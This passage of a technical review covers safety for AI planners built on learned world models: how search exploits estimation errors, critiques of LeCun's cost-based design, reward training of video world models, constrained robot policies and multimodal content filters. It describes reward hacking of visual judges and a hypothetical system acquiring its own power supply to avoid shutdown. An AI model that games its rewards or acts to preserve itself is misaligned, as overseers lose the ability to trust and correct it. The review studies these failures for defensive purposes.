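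Suppose n plans all have the same true risk R, and the model's estimate for each is R plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. Each estimate is right on average, but the planner picks the lowest, and the average of the lowest is

R − m_n s

where m_n is the average largest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 plans m_n is about 2.5, and for 1,000 it is about 3.2. The planner therefore underestimates the risk of the plan that looks safest by about 2.5s or 3.2s on average, although that plan is no safer than the others.

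This matters for a safety check that uses the same estimates. Suppose every plan has a true risk of 10, s is 2, and the planner rejects any plan with an estimated risk above 6. It should reject all of them.

| Plans searched | Average estimate for the safest-looking plan | Chance that at least one plan passes the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 20.6% |
| 100 | 5.0 | 90.0% |
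| 1,000 | 3.5 | over 99.9% |

The check wrongly passes about one in 44 randomly chosen plans, but when a planner searches 100 plans for one that passes, the check wrongly passes at least one of them nine times out of ten. A developer who tested the check only on random plans might therefore consider it acceptable.

This example is harsher than most real cases because it assumes the errors are independent. One model scores all the plans, so its errors on similar plans tend to be correlated. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, the average underestimate for 100 plans halves to about 1.25s. Shared errors can still be dangerous, because a model that no longer represents the drip stand scores every plan that passes it too favorably.

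Search also helps somewhat when plans differ in true risk. If their true risks vary as much as the estimation errors do, the plan with the lowest estimated risk out of 100 is about 1.8s safer than a typical plan, but its estimated risk is also about 1.8s too low.

The problem gets worse if the model is less accurate about some plans than others. Suppose again that all 100 plans are equally risky, but the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 for 90 familiar plans and 4 for the ten that are unlike its training data. The safest-looking familiar plan will seem about 2.5 units safer than it is, and the safest-looking unfamiliar plan about 6.2 units safer, so the planner will usually choose one of the ten unfamiliar plans.

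One remedy is to have the model estimate its own uncertainty and penalize uncertain plans. This helps only if the estimates are accurate for the plans the search selects, and estimates that are accurate on average can still be wrong for those plans. Wang and colleagues cite COMBO, a method for learning from a fixed dataset, whose developers report that unreliable uncertainty estimates harmed performance in some settings.

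### LeCun's case for objective-driven systems

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and now chairs the startup AMI Labs, regards planning with a world model as a way to make AI safer. The design comes from LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and chooses actions in a loop:

1. A perception module turns sensor data into a state s[0].
2. An actor proposes a sequence of actions.
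3. The world model predicts the states s[1], …, s[T] that would follow.
4. A cost module scores each state and adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the actions to lower the total, and steps 3 to 5 repeat.
6. The system carries out the first action or first few actions, then starts again from what it observes.

The cost of a state s is

C(s) = Σ u_i IC_i(s) + Σ v_j TC_j(s)

IC_i are intrinsic costs, which developers build in and training can't change. For a robot, they might measure excessive force or heat. TC_j come from a critic, a module trained to predict later intrinsic costs so that the planner doesn't have to simulate everything. u_i and v_j are weights. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), a set of slides from a lecture at Brown University, puts guardrail costs on the predicted states along the way and a task cost on the final one.

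The argument for safety has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system chooses actions by optimization at run time, so it can check a plan before acting on it.
2. Developers can write safety constraints as explicit costs.
3. The world model predicts the consequences that those costs refer to.
4. Developers therefore don't need to train safety into the system through examples.

LeCun's recent statements mostly defend this by contrast with language models. *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) quotes him as saying that producing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous". In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he argues that fine-tuning on experts' answers always leaves a long tail of questions that the training didn't cover. He was talking about wrong answers in general,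 but the point also applies to safety. In the bounding-box experiments, for example, refusals learned for written answers did not extend to coordinates. A cost on predicted consequences would apply whatever form the action took.

At an event in Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain language models completely, and that objective-driven systems could assess safety constraints before acting, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026). He admitted this would not be simple but called it an engineering problem. He also said that fine-tuning can keep language models from giving dangerous answers, according to 박's report on the same event, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026).

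Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarizes his position as a claim that future systems will be "safe by construction". That claim depends heavily on its premises.

### Whether the planner checks every action

The 2022 design can act without planning. In its reactive mode, a policy maps the current state directly to an action, without using the world model or the cost to choose it. LeCun proposes training this policy to imitate the planner's best actions, because planning is slow and the system can plan for only one task at a time. A practised skill would then run without the check assumed in the first premise, and the policy's imitation errors would directly affect the robot's movements.

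The paper partly answers this by noting that the policy's output can also serve as a starting point for the planner. Developers could require this planning step for risky actions, or add a latent safety filter that checks the policy's choice separately. Either would restore a run-time check but slow the system somewhat.

The contrast with language models is also less sharp than it appears in the lecture slides. In the interview with James Manyika of Google, LeCun acknowledges that in some systems a language model generates many candidates and a separate network picks the best. He considers this a primitive form of search, but it means that world-model planners are not the only systems that optimize at run time. These language-model systems may have similar trouble with errors in the scoring network.

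### Whether costs can express the constraints

A safety cost doesn't necessarily act as a constraint. The 2022 formula adds the cost terms together, so a large enough gain on the task can outweigh it. If the hospital robot's model correctly predicts the 40% chance of collision, the planner chooses the detour when that chance has a weight of 100. With a weight of 2, it risks hitting the stand, because that route's total cost is 6 + 2 × 0.4 = 6.8, compared with 9 for the detour. Any weight below 7.5 leads to the same wrong choice. The intrinsic cost terms can't change, but a module called the configurator sets their weights for each task, so a safety term could still have too little influence.

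Treating guardrails as hard limits would avoid that trade-off, but someone still has to choose what to limit. A limit on average cost, as in Safe RLHF-V, lets many safe outcomes offset a few disasters. If 990 trips have a cost of 0 and ten have a cost of 100, the average is 1, the same as if every trip had a minor bump with a cost of 1. A limit on the probability of an accident, or on what may happen in any single trip, would treat these two cases very differently.

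In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) accepts that LeCun's architecture might lead to controllable AI, but only if someone works out what to put in the intrinsic cost module. LeCun's paper mentions pain, hunger, curiosity, enjoyment of human company and discomfort at human pain, but it gives no formula for the social drives and no argument that the resulting system would stay under control.

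Some of these drives could make the system harder to control. If a low battery counts as hunger and the system predicts that people may not recharge it, then gaining control of its own power supply lowers its expected cost. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Byrnes doubts that developers could avoid the problem by leaving such drives out, because curiosity may be necessary for the system to learn at all, and useful goals like designing a better solar cell create the same incentive.

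The drives meant to make the system kind are even harder to design. The paper doesn't say how they would work, so Byrnes imagines one way to build them. People label video frames by answering questions such as "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?" and "Is a human in pain right now?" on a scale from 1 to 10. Developers train a network to predict a weighted average of the answers, then freeze it and install it as an intrinsic cost. The network might then give an excellent score to a room of people strapped to beds and drugged until they praise the machine. In a milder example, the system makes films of happy people and finds that certain textures raise the score further.

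The scoring network must generalize to scenes unlike those that people labelled, and the critic must estimate costs for plans unlike any the system has tried. The planner makes both harder because it searches for low costs, so it tends to find cases where either part is wrong. This is model exploitation again, with the error in the cost instead of the predicted state.

A commenter replied that LeCun's cost module receives the latent state, not raw video, which might make it harder to fool with odd textures. Byrnes agreed that this could reduce one problem but pointed to two new ones. First, people would have to label internal states that they may not be able to interpret. Second, the latent state changes as the world model learns, while the cost module must stay fixed, so the module could end up measuring something different. Another commenter suggested training separate networks to translate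 the states into text and letting the world model change only slowly. That might work, but it would give up some of the fast adaptation that LeCun wants.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), a longer reply, proposes changes to the architecture. It concedes that the problem of plans that exploit the critic is unsolved, even in humans, and recommends relying more on explicit scientific models than on intuitive guesses.

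The strength of the critique depends on what the system is for. Developers of a robot arm can measure force and speed directly, and the worst outcomes are fairly easy to list. A system that plans freely in human society needs costs for things like deception, which no sensor measures. Developers would probably have to learn those costs from human judgements, as in preference tuning. The conclusion that safety doesn't depend on training examples would then no longer hold, because developers would be using examples to train the cost instead of the policy.

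That move could still be worthwhile, because people might find it easier to judge outcomes than to demonstrate the right action in every situation, and developers can test a separate cost module on its own. Byrnes himself thinks it matters that the world model and the critic are distinct parts with known roles, since this allows interventions that a single network wouldn't.

*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes for recent incidents with AI agents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Better sandboxes would help with any kind of agent. But if the agents caused harm by doing what they were asked, part of the problem was what the request left out, and an objective-driven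 system has the same problem when its objectives leave something out.

### Whether the predictions contain what the costs need

A guardrail against hitting people works only if the predicted state includes them. LeCun favours joint-embedding models partly because they can ignore details that are irrelevant or unpredictable. It makes sense to ignore how leaves move in the wind, but whether a child will run out from behind a parked car is also hard to predict, and if the model omits the child, the guardrail can't detect the danger. LeCun's 2022 design increases this risk by tuning perception to the information relevant to the current task, which may not include everything the guardrail needs.

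The 2022 paper says the world model must be able to represent several possible futures. A planner could then reject a plan if any likely future contains a collision. This works only if the model includes the collision among those futures, and developers can't confirm that it does just by checking that the most likely future is accurate.

Planning at several levels raises a similar difficulty. In the lecture's example, the high-level plan for a trip from New York to Paris is to reach the airport, and lower levels turn this into going down to the street and finding a taxi. Guardrails apply at each level, but they could all miss a hazard that is both small and far in the future, because higher levels predict further ahead in less detail and lower levels predict in detail only over a short time.

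To deal with unreliable predictions, LeCun says future systems should predict how reliable each prediction is, though in the interview he brings this up to explain curiosity. When the outcome of an action is uncertain, the system should take the action, see what happens and correct its model. Infants learn about gravity this way by dropping toys from a highchair. But a robot near a patient should usually avoid actions whose results it can't predict. A system might do both by exploring only where mistakes would do little harm, but it needs a reliable way to recognise such places before it has explored them.

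Byrnes considers penalizing plans that are too unfamiliar as a cautious option. He sees some promise in it but expects the obvious versions to severely limit the system's ability to learn and do research. That limitation may be acceptable for a hospital robot, but it is a bigger problem for the systems LeCun hopes to build, which should accomplish new tasks without being trained on them.

### Evidence from working systems

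Engineers have used model-predictive control for decades, and LeCun presents this design as a version of it in which the world model and part of the cost function are learned. The older track record is less reassuring when these parts are learned, because engineers can state and check the assumptions of a controller built on known equations. LeCun often compares AI safety with aviation, and in Seoul he said that with proper standards AI development would be safer than building jets. For the comparison to hold, developers would need similar knowledge of when a learned model fails.

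The 2026 lecture presents several joint-embedding models that plan robot actions, including DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel. In its diagram of planning with DINO-World, the cost is the distance between the predicted final state and a target state, with no guardrail cost. Such demonstrations support the claim that these models can plan, but they don't test whether guardrails prevent harm.

Other researchers have tested explicit safety costs in agents that learn a model of their environment. Wang and colleagues discuss SafeDreamer, which evaluated task reward and safety cost separately, and CAP, which studied how errors in a learned model make real costs differ from predicted ones. A third study, CASE, found that policies with explicit constraints could still violate them while learning and exploring. All three used costs specified by the researchers, so they couldn't reveal harms the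 researchers hadn't thought to include.

Some related methods offer formal guarantees under stated conditions. One verifies stability within a particular region of states. Another shows that a backup controller can recover within a limited time span, assuming known dynamics and a known distribution of disturbances. If the robot leaves that region or the assumptions fail, it may still recover, but recovery is no longer guaranteed.

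There is also a little evidence from hardware. According to the survey, Domberg and Schildbach detected unexpected forces on a real quadcopter by comparing its behaviour with a world model's predictions. Detection alone would not prevent a crash, because the aircraft would still need enough time and a suitable manoeuvre to avoid it.

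## Training world models with preferences and rewards

An annotator who compares two chat replies can usually say which is better. For two predicted videos, "better" could mean at least three things: that the video matches what really happened (accuracy), looks physically right (plausibility), or contains nothing objectionable (acceptability).

### What it means to prefer a prediction

Suppose a robot arm reaches across a table and knocks a glass to the floor. A predicted video in which the glass wobbles and stays upright is plausible and more pleasant to watch, but wrong. A blurry video of the glass falling looks worse but shows the event correctly. A sharp video of the glass shattering on a child's foot could be accurate and plausible, but a public video service might still not want to show it.

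The survey *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment for video generators to include following the user's intent, respecting physics and avoiding unsafe outcomes, and notes that such objectives can conflict. The list doesn't include matching what really happened, presumably because a video made from a text prompt usually has no true outcome to match. A forecast does have one, and a reward for pleasant outcomes can make the forecast inaccurate.

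Take the hospital robot again, and suppose its world model correctly predicts a 40% chance of hitting the drip stand. Annotators prefer the videos without a collision, so a reward model scores those one point higher. If training maximises this reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model, the best solution gives each possible future y the probability

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

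With β at 0.25, the predicted odds of a collision fall by a factor of about 55, which lowers the predicted chance from 40% to 1.2%. The planner's cost for driving straight on falls from 46 to 7.2, below the detour's 9, so the robot drives on even though the true chance of hitting the stand is still 40%. The annotators reasonably disliked collisions, but that preference should have gone into the planner's cost function instead of the forecast.

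Whether a predicted failure is a mistake also depends on the model's input. Some robot video models take a written instruction and generate a video of a robot carrying it out. Another program can use that video as a plan, so a video of a failed grasp is a bad plan. Other models take motor commands and predict the result, so a failed grasp may be the correct prediction if the commands would cause one.

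World models can overestimate success even without such a reward. *ProWorld* (2026) compared robot policies' success rates inside a world model with their real success rates, across 12 policy-task combinations. A line fitted to the results put the simulated success rate at about 18% for a policy that never succeeds in reality. After the researchers added data on failures to the training set, this figure fell to about 11%.

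### Group-relative policy optimization, step by step

Much of the work on rewarding world models uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method that judges each output against others for the same input. For a world model, one round goes like this:

1. Give the model one situation and action, and sample G predictions.
2. Score each prediction to get rewards R_1, …, R_G.
3. Turn each reward into an advantage, A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R).
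4. For each token of each prediction, compute the ratio ρ of its probability under the current model to its probability when the model sampled it.
5. Adjust the model to raise the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A), minus a penalty for moving away from a reference copy.

The clip function keeps ρ between 1−ε and 1+ε. If ε is 0.2, making a token from a good prediction more likely stops increasing the training objective once the token is 20% more likely than when it was sampled. This limits how much one lucky sample can change the model.

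Suppose four predictions have errors of 0.20, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.30, and the reward is minus the error. The advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training favours the first prediction and discourages the last. The advantages would be the same if every error were ten times larger, because GRPO compares predictions only within the group. It therefore reinforces the best of the four even when all are poor. If none of the four shows the glass falling, training cannot reinforce that outcome.

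### Rewarding closeness to what happened

Accuracy is the easiest of the three targets to reward, because recorded data already contain the next state. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *RLVR-World*, sampled several next-state predictions from a pretrained world model, compared each with the true next state s′, and used GRPO to reinforce the closer ones. For an error measure D and a prediction ŝ′, the reward is

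R = −D(ŝ′, s′)

For a measure where higher is better, such as accuracy, the minus sign disappears. The method requires no annotators and no reward model.

The first test used text games, in which a language model with 1.5 billion parameters predicted how the game's state would change after an action such as cleaning a dish. Supervised fine-tuning gave 32.87% accuracy. Training with a reward of 1 for an exactly correct prediction and 0 otherwise raised it to 57.01%, and a reward designed for the task raised it to 63.24%. Most of the gain came from cases where the action changed nothing, in which accuracy rose from 38.88% to 83.66%. When the action did change the state, accuracy rose only from 24.21% to 33.80%. These cases matter more for safety, because an accident is a change of state.

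On web pages, the model predicted which items would change after a click. Its F1 score rose from 49.94% to 65.11%. F1 combines the share of predicted changes that were right with the share of real changes the model found. A web agent that used the model to compare possible actions then completed 14.29% of its tasks, up from 12.06%.

For video, Wu and colleagues used recordings of a robot working at a table. The model received one frame and a series of actions and predicted the next seven frames. The reward penalized average pixel error and LPIPS, which measures how much two images differ in a neural network's features. Training with this reward lowered LPIPS from 14.8 to 13.4 on their scale. The share of predictions that largely copied earlier frames fell from 48.6% to 9.9%. Copying had been an easy shortcut because about a fifth of the tokens in each frame were the same as in the frame before.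 Discarding repetitive samples from the original model only lowered LPIPS to 14.4, so the reward training did more than stop the copying. It took a few hundred steps, while 150,000 more steps of ordinary training only lowered LPIPS to 14.5.

Models generally did best on whichever measure had served as their reward. This is useful if the measure captures what matters, but a gripper that bumps a glass may change very few pixels, so a model can lower its average frame error without getting the contact right. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) has the model continue from frames it generated itself, which trains it on the errors that compound over a long rollout, but it still rewards visual closeness.

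A reward for accuracy can also train a model to leave out rare accidents. Suppose an action causes a spill 10% of the time, and the model earns one point whenever its prediction matches the recording. A model that predicts a spill 10% of the time earns 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 points on average, while one that never predicts a spill earns 0.90. The reward therefore favours the model that leaves out the spill, even though it includes no preference for pleasant outcomes. Ordinary likelihood training doesn't have this flaw, because its loss is lowest when the model predicts the true probabilities.

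One of the video results is consistent with this kind of narrowing. The reward-trained model's single prediction beat the best of five from the original model, but when each model made 100 predictions, the original model's best was closer to the truth. Reward training seems to have improved typical predictions but reduced their range. The experiment doesn't show that accidents were among the lost predictions, but this would be worth checking before using the model for planning that must account for every likely future.

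### Learned judges for robot video

A reward model can score qualities that pixel error misses. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 annotated video-instruction pairs for *ROBOALIGN-R1*. The videos included generated clips and deliberately degraded real recordings. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model, the teacher, to score videos on six dimensions, including instruction following, contact realism and physics.

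The teacher was too slow to score every sample during training, so the researchers trained a 98-million-parameter student to imitate it at about 50 videos per second. GRPO then used the student's scores as rewards. The world model could learn to produce videos that score well without being better, which is called reward hacking. To limit this, the researchers regularly had the teacher score new videos from the world model and used those scores to update the student.

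The tuned model scored 8.52 out of 10, compared with 7.74 for the strongest alternative. The judge was the teacher whose scores had trained the student, and Wu and colleagues call this an in-domain proxy. A separate vision-language model and a small blinded human study supported the main ranking. Refreshing the student keeps it close to the teacher but can't correct the teacher's mistakes.

The scoring also mixes task success with accurate prediction. The world model receives the robot's actions, but the judge receives only the instruction and the video. The judge can give up to three points for following the instruction, two for successful manipulation, and one for an outcome consistent with the action. If the robot's actions would make the gripper miss the cup, a false video of a clean grasp could score higher than an accurate video of the miss. This may rarely matter when nearly all the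 recorded actions succeed, but a planner also needs predictions for actions that fail.

Hacking does occur with visual rewards. In *Step Back to Move Forward* (2026), GRPO training on one image-quality reward produced exaggerated highlights and strange lighting. People preferred the output of an alternative method in about 70% of comparisons, although its reward scores were slightly lower. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, found four patterns in robot video:

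- blur, shadow or an obstacle hides the physical errors;
- the robot hardly moves, so little can go wrong;
- the background becomes simpler;
- the video seems to fit the prompt but breaks physical laws.

They also gave two general-purpose video reward models 60 clips that automatic labels marked as failed or impossible to judge. Both models gave every clip a positive score. Adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing in GRPO, so positive scores for failures are not a problem as long as successes score higher. However, one video with a hidden defect received 0.79 out of 1.

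Their own judge first describes the video without seeing the instruction, then checks it against a fixed list of requirements, and gives a score of zero when the evidence shows failure. With one underlying model, the judge gave positive scores to none of the 60 clips, and with another, to three. Without the rule that sets failures to zero, the counts were 48 and 51. They had used the same clips while developing the judge, so new videos might be harder to judge. The rule makes sense for their models, which generate a video from a starting image and an instruction. In a model that forecasts the results of motor commands, it would penalize correct predictions of failure.

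In *WorldPhy*, Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) focused on physical plausibility. Four annotators with robotics experience rated about 2,000 generated videos, answering yes or no on six physical criteria and on whether the video followed the instruction. Over 12,000 ratings remained after filtering, and most were used to train a reward model, WorldPhyReward. It agreed with 73.7% of the held-out ratings, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best general model they tested, agreed with 71.1%.

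WorldPhyReward also predicted which of two videos people preferred in 39 of 50 pairs from generators included in its training data and 38 of 50 pairs from new generators. The best competitors got 25 and 28 right, respectively. With 50 pairs, 38 correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy of about 63% to 86%, so the similar results make a large drop on new generators unlikely but don't prove that WorldPhyReward works equally well on them.

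WorldPhyReward was least accurate at judging whether contact causes the right response (69.5%) and whether objects have proper support and move correctly (65.8%). It also gave all 13 video models in the benchmark their lowest scores on these two criteria. Typical errors include an object rising while the gripper is empty. The judge is therefore least reliable on the errors that seem most common, which also bear directly on whether a robot drops or hits something. Chu and colleagues leave training world models with it to future work.

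### When the more physical video shows the wrong thing

Preference pairs based on physics can also favor videos that match their prompts less well. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Physical Preferences Meet Semantic Constraints*, generated two videos for each of 10,000 prompts and had an automated judge choose the more physically plausible one. A separate model scored how well each video matched its prompt, and in 51.5% of pairs the preferred video scored lower than the rejected one.

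Training on preference pairs chosen for physical realism, without a further check, assumes that the physically better video also fits the prompt. When one prompt asked for a slice of lemon, the preferred video had better bubbles and a more convincing plunge into the water, but it showed a whole lemon. Direct preference optimization would raise the probability of everything in that video, including the whole lemon.

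The 51.5% conflict rate suggests that physical quality and prompt match are nearly unrelated rather than opposed, since unrelated goals would conflict in about half of pairs. Meng and colleagues nevertheless describe the conflict as systematic. Some of the conflicts must be noise, because the two videos differed only in their random starting point and the automated judge agreed with people on 75.54% of pairs. Comparing two videos was still far more reliable than rating them separately, which gave 18.06% agreement.

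Their remedy keeps the conflicting pairs but gives them less weight. Let ΔS be the preferred video's prompt-match score minus the rejected video's. The pair's weight in the loss is 1 if ΔS is zero or more, and otherwise

W = exp(ΔS / 0.02)

A conflict of −0.01 reduces the weight to 0.61, and a conflict of −0.05 reduces it to 0.08. For the first 1,000 of 3,000 steps, training uses only the pairs without a conflict.

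| Training | Match to the prompt (VBench, out of 100) | Physics (VideoPhy-2, out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.65 | 3.675 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 77.51 | 3.743 |
| Then ordinary preference tuning | 77.01 | 3.755 |
| Then weighted tuning, one stage | 77.08 | 3.766 |
| Then weighted tuning, two stages | 78.25 | 3.775 |

Ordinary preference tuning lowered the prompt-match score by half a point, so the drift was small. Most of the recovery came from adding the two-stage schedule to the weights. The claim that the method doubles physical performance is based on the hardest part of VideoPhy-2, where the score rose from 0.039 to 0.078, which is still very low.

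In an action-conditioned world model, motor commands replace the prompt. A judge who sees only the videos might prefer a smooth movement to the left when the command was to move right. The planner would then receive a convincing prediction for the wrong action. *RobotAPO* (2026), which applies preference tuning to robot video, similarly notes that a plausible video can still be useless for execution if it gets the timing of contact wrong.

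### Whether better scores gave safer behaviour

None of these results shows that a higher-scoring world model makes a robot safer. The downstream tests in *RLVR-World* measured whether web agents completed their tasks and whether simulated success rates matched real ones. The main results for RoboAlign-R1 are scores for the videos themselves.

A world model's visual quality is only loosely linked to task success, which is itself not the same as safety. *World-in-World* (2025) tested world models in a closed loop and found that visual quality alone didn't guarantee task success. Controllability, meaning how well the prediction follows the chosen action, mattered more. In *WorldArena* (2026), the commercial video models Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 looked best but showed only limited improvement on robot-specific measures.

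A direct test would compare the number of collisions when the same planner uses a world model tuned for better predictions and an untuned copy. The closest available study, *SafeDojo* (2026), changes how the robot's policy is trained instead, so it is more relevant to the alternative of leaving the world model's predictions alone and penalising unsafe actions.

### Constraining the policy instead

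A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements, so it is a policy, not a world model. To make such a model safer, *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) specifies safety requirements, deliberately elicits unsafe behaviour, and then trains the policy to maximise task reward under a limit on average safety cost. Safe RLHF-V also maximises reward under a cost limit, but in *SafeVLA* the cost comes from the robot's actions. Penalising collisions is appropriate here because it changes the robot's actions without changing estimates of their effects.

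Experience for training robots is hard to collect. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, points out that physical trials are expensive and that unsafe exploration by a robot, unlike text generation, has physical consequences. *SafeDojo* avoids real trials by training the policy inside a video world model. Half of the 1,500 simulated recordings used to train the world model and its safety components contain collisions, which the policy has to learn to avoid.

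For each starting image and instruction, the policy tries 16 action sequences in the world model. One classifier scores task progress from the predicted frames. Another estimates the chance of hitting an obstacle at each step, using the latent state and the proposed actions. The cost of a sequence is the average over its 16 riskiest steps, so a long harmless movement can't dilute a short dangerous one. GRPO then uses the advantage

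A = A_reward − η · A_cost

where the weight η adjusts during training as λ does in Safe RLHF-V, with an allowed average cost of 0.2.

The researchers compared this with SafeVLA, which doesn't use a world model, and with WMPO and WoVR, which train policies in world models without a safety constraint. All the policies started from the same model, which had been fine-tuned on collision-free demonstrations. The last column of the table can be calculated from the two before it.

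| Policy training | Safety constraint | Tasks completed | Completed without collision | Share of completions with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | No | 52.12% | 39.00% | 25% |
| WMPO | No | 60.62% | 44.88% | 26% |
| WoVR | No | 50.62% | 37.62% | 26% |
| SafeVLA | Yes | 54.25% | 45.00% | 17% |
| *SafeDojo* | Yes | 64.50% | 53.25% | 17% |

WMPO completed more tasks than the starting policy, but about a quarter of its completions still involved a collision. The two methods with a safety constraint, *SafeDojo* and SafeVLA, both cut that share to about 17%, so *SafeDojo*'s lead over SafeVLA comes from completing more tasks. These shares exclude collisions during failed attempts. With obstacles in positions not used in training, the two were practically tied, with *SafeDojo* completing 49.62% of tasks safely and SafeVLA 49.50%.

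The results also show that good-looking video wasn't enough to increase safe task completion. On the longest tasks, the world model had nearly its best score on a standard video-quality measure, yet *SafeDojo* safely completed 34% of tasks, the same as the starting policy. On a set of object-handling tasks, the world model had its worst video score of the four task sets, but safe completions rose from 26% to 49%. Four task sets can't establish a pattern, and the lack of improvement on the longest tasks may be partly because errors have more time to build up.

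A policy trained this way may also learn to exploit the model by favouring actions whose risk the safety classifier underestimates. The average predicted cost ended at 0.101, well under the limit of 0.2, but the researchers say this doesn't show that the real robot would meet its safety constraint. The classifier also treats a light touch and a hard blow alike. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) offers a partial remedy for such errors, but applies it to task success rather than safety. After each round, it runs the updated policy in its target environment and retrains the world model on the successes and near-successes.

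*VLSA* (2025) criticises SafeVLA because a constraint applied during training doesn't guarantee safety at run time. *ShieldVLA* (2026) adds that penalising the average safety cost tends to leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. It estimates the region from which the robot can stay safe, then trains the robot to do the task inside that region and to recover near its edge. It reports a 57% lower safety cost on average and a task success rate 0.13 higher than SafeVLA's.

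*VLSA* proposes AEGIS, a filter that corrects the policy's actions as the robot moves. In *SafeDojo*'s tests, 12% of the tasks completed with AEGIS involved a collision, the lowest share of any method. But with the filter, the robot completed 32.38% of its tasks, compared with 52.12% without it, so it also completed fewer tasks safely.

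## Content filters for images, video and generated worlds

Most filters for chatbots look for content such as violence, fraud or sexual material, whereas AEGIS corrects a robot's movements. Versions of these content filters now exist for images and video, and NVIDIA has built one for a world model.

### From text filters to multimodal ones

Many recent content filters are themselves language models. Developers give the model a policy, the content to judge and a format for the answer, and it generates a verdict instead of a reply. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard*, write this as

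f(x, P) → (y, z, c)

where x is the content, P is the policy, y is "safe" or "unsafe", z is optional written reasoning, and c is the category or rule that the content breaks. The content can be a request, a reply or both, with or without images. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-UBench*, give the example of an image sent with the question "How to rob a bank?". The filter should return "unsafe" and the category "Illegal Activity".

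Meta's Llama Guard classifies text using a fixed list of harm categories. Llama Guard 3 Vision extended this to conversations about images, and Llama Guard 4 judges both prompts and replies in multimodal conversations. Neither does nearly as well with images as with text. The table gives average F1 scores, out of 100, for detecting unsafe content. The first two columns of scores come from *SafeAtlas-VL* and the last from Bai and colleagues, who used a partly different set of tests.

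| Filter | Four text tests | Seven multimodal tests | Eight multimodal tests (SingGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 71.7 | 28.7 | 41.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 74.4 | 45.1 | 50.3 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 80.6 | 73.6 | 64.8 |
| SafeAtlas Guard-8B | 83.7 | 79.7 | – |
| SingGuard-8B | – | – | 90.9 |

Some of the gap may come from differences in policy. In Bai and colleagues' tests on images without any text, Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 83 for pornography but less than 1 for weapons. A photograph of a gun doesn't necessarily break a policy about helping people commit violence, so a filter can apply one policy correctly and still score badly on labels based on another.

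*SafeAtlas-VL* uses such disagreements as training data. Its developers ran three existing filters on each request and reply. One filter has three possible verdicts and the other two have two each, and the developers sorted the 12 possible combinations into five levels of risk. The resulting filter estimates a probability for each level, calculates the average level μ, and reports a score of 100(μ − 1)/4. If it gives level 4 a probability of 60% and level 5 a probability of 40%, then μ is 4.4 and the score is 85. When two scores differed by at least 50 points, people's rankings matched the scores 96.6% of the time. When they differed by less than five points, the rankings matched 34.4% of the time, partly because people could call a tie.

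This approach labels harmful content clearly safe if all three filters miss the harm. One of the three handles only text, so it can't detect a danger visible only in the image. However, human reviewers found 94.3% of a sample of 4,500 items correct.

### What written reasoning adds

GuardReasoner-VL and several later filters write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended this to video and audio. During reinforcement learning, its filter receives half a point each for correct verdicts on the request and the reply. It is penalized for excessive length only if both verdicts are right, so training doesn't discourage long reasoning on cases the filter still gets wrong.

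Bai and colleagues measured how much reasoning helps by running one filter in three modes. The fast mode gives a verdict immediately, and the slow mode checks the content against each rule in writing. The hybrid mode starts with a verdict y and computes

s = p(y) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe))

If s is above a chosen threshold, the filter stops there, and otherwise it continues with the written check.

| Mode | Seconds per item | Multimodal tests (F1) | Text replies (F1) | Accuracy when the policy changes |
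|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.43 | 90.2 | 87.7 | 72.0% |
| Hybrid | 0.67 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 73.8% |
| Slow | 7.28 | 91.0 | 87.0 | 74.2% |

Slow reasoning took 17 times as long as a fast verdict and barely changed the results on fixed policies. It helped somewhat more when the policy changed, with a gain of about two percentage points.

The last column tests whether a filter follows the rules it is currently given. A company might add a ban on a certain kind of financial advice without retraining the filter. When a new rule made previously acceptable content unsafe, SingGuard's slow mode enforced it in 57.0% of cases, compared with 38.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model. When a rule change made unsafe content acceptable, SingGuard was right in 72.2% of cases and Qwen3-VL-8B in 73.8%. SingGuard is better at enforcing new restrictions, but a company still couldn't rely on it to apply a new rule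 just because the rule is in the prompt.

### Omni-UBench

Omni-UBench measures false alarms as well as missed harm. Its 183,977 samples come from 37 existing datasets of text, images, audio and video, and about 22% are harmless. The main comparison covers seven general-purpose models prompted to act as filters and eight dedicated filters.

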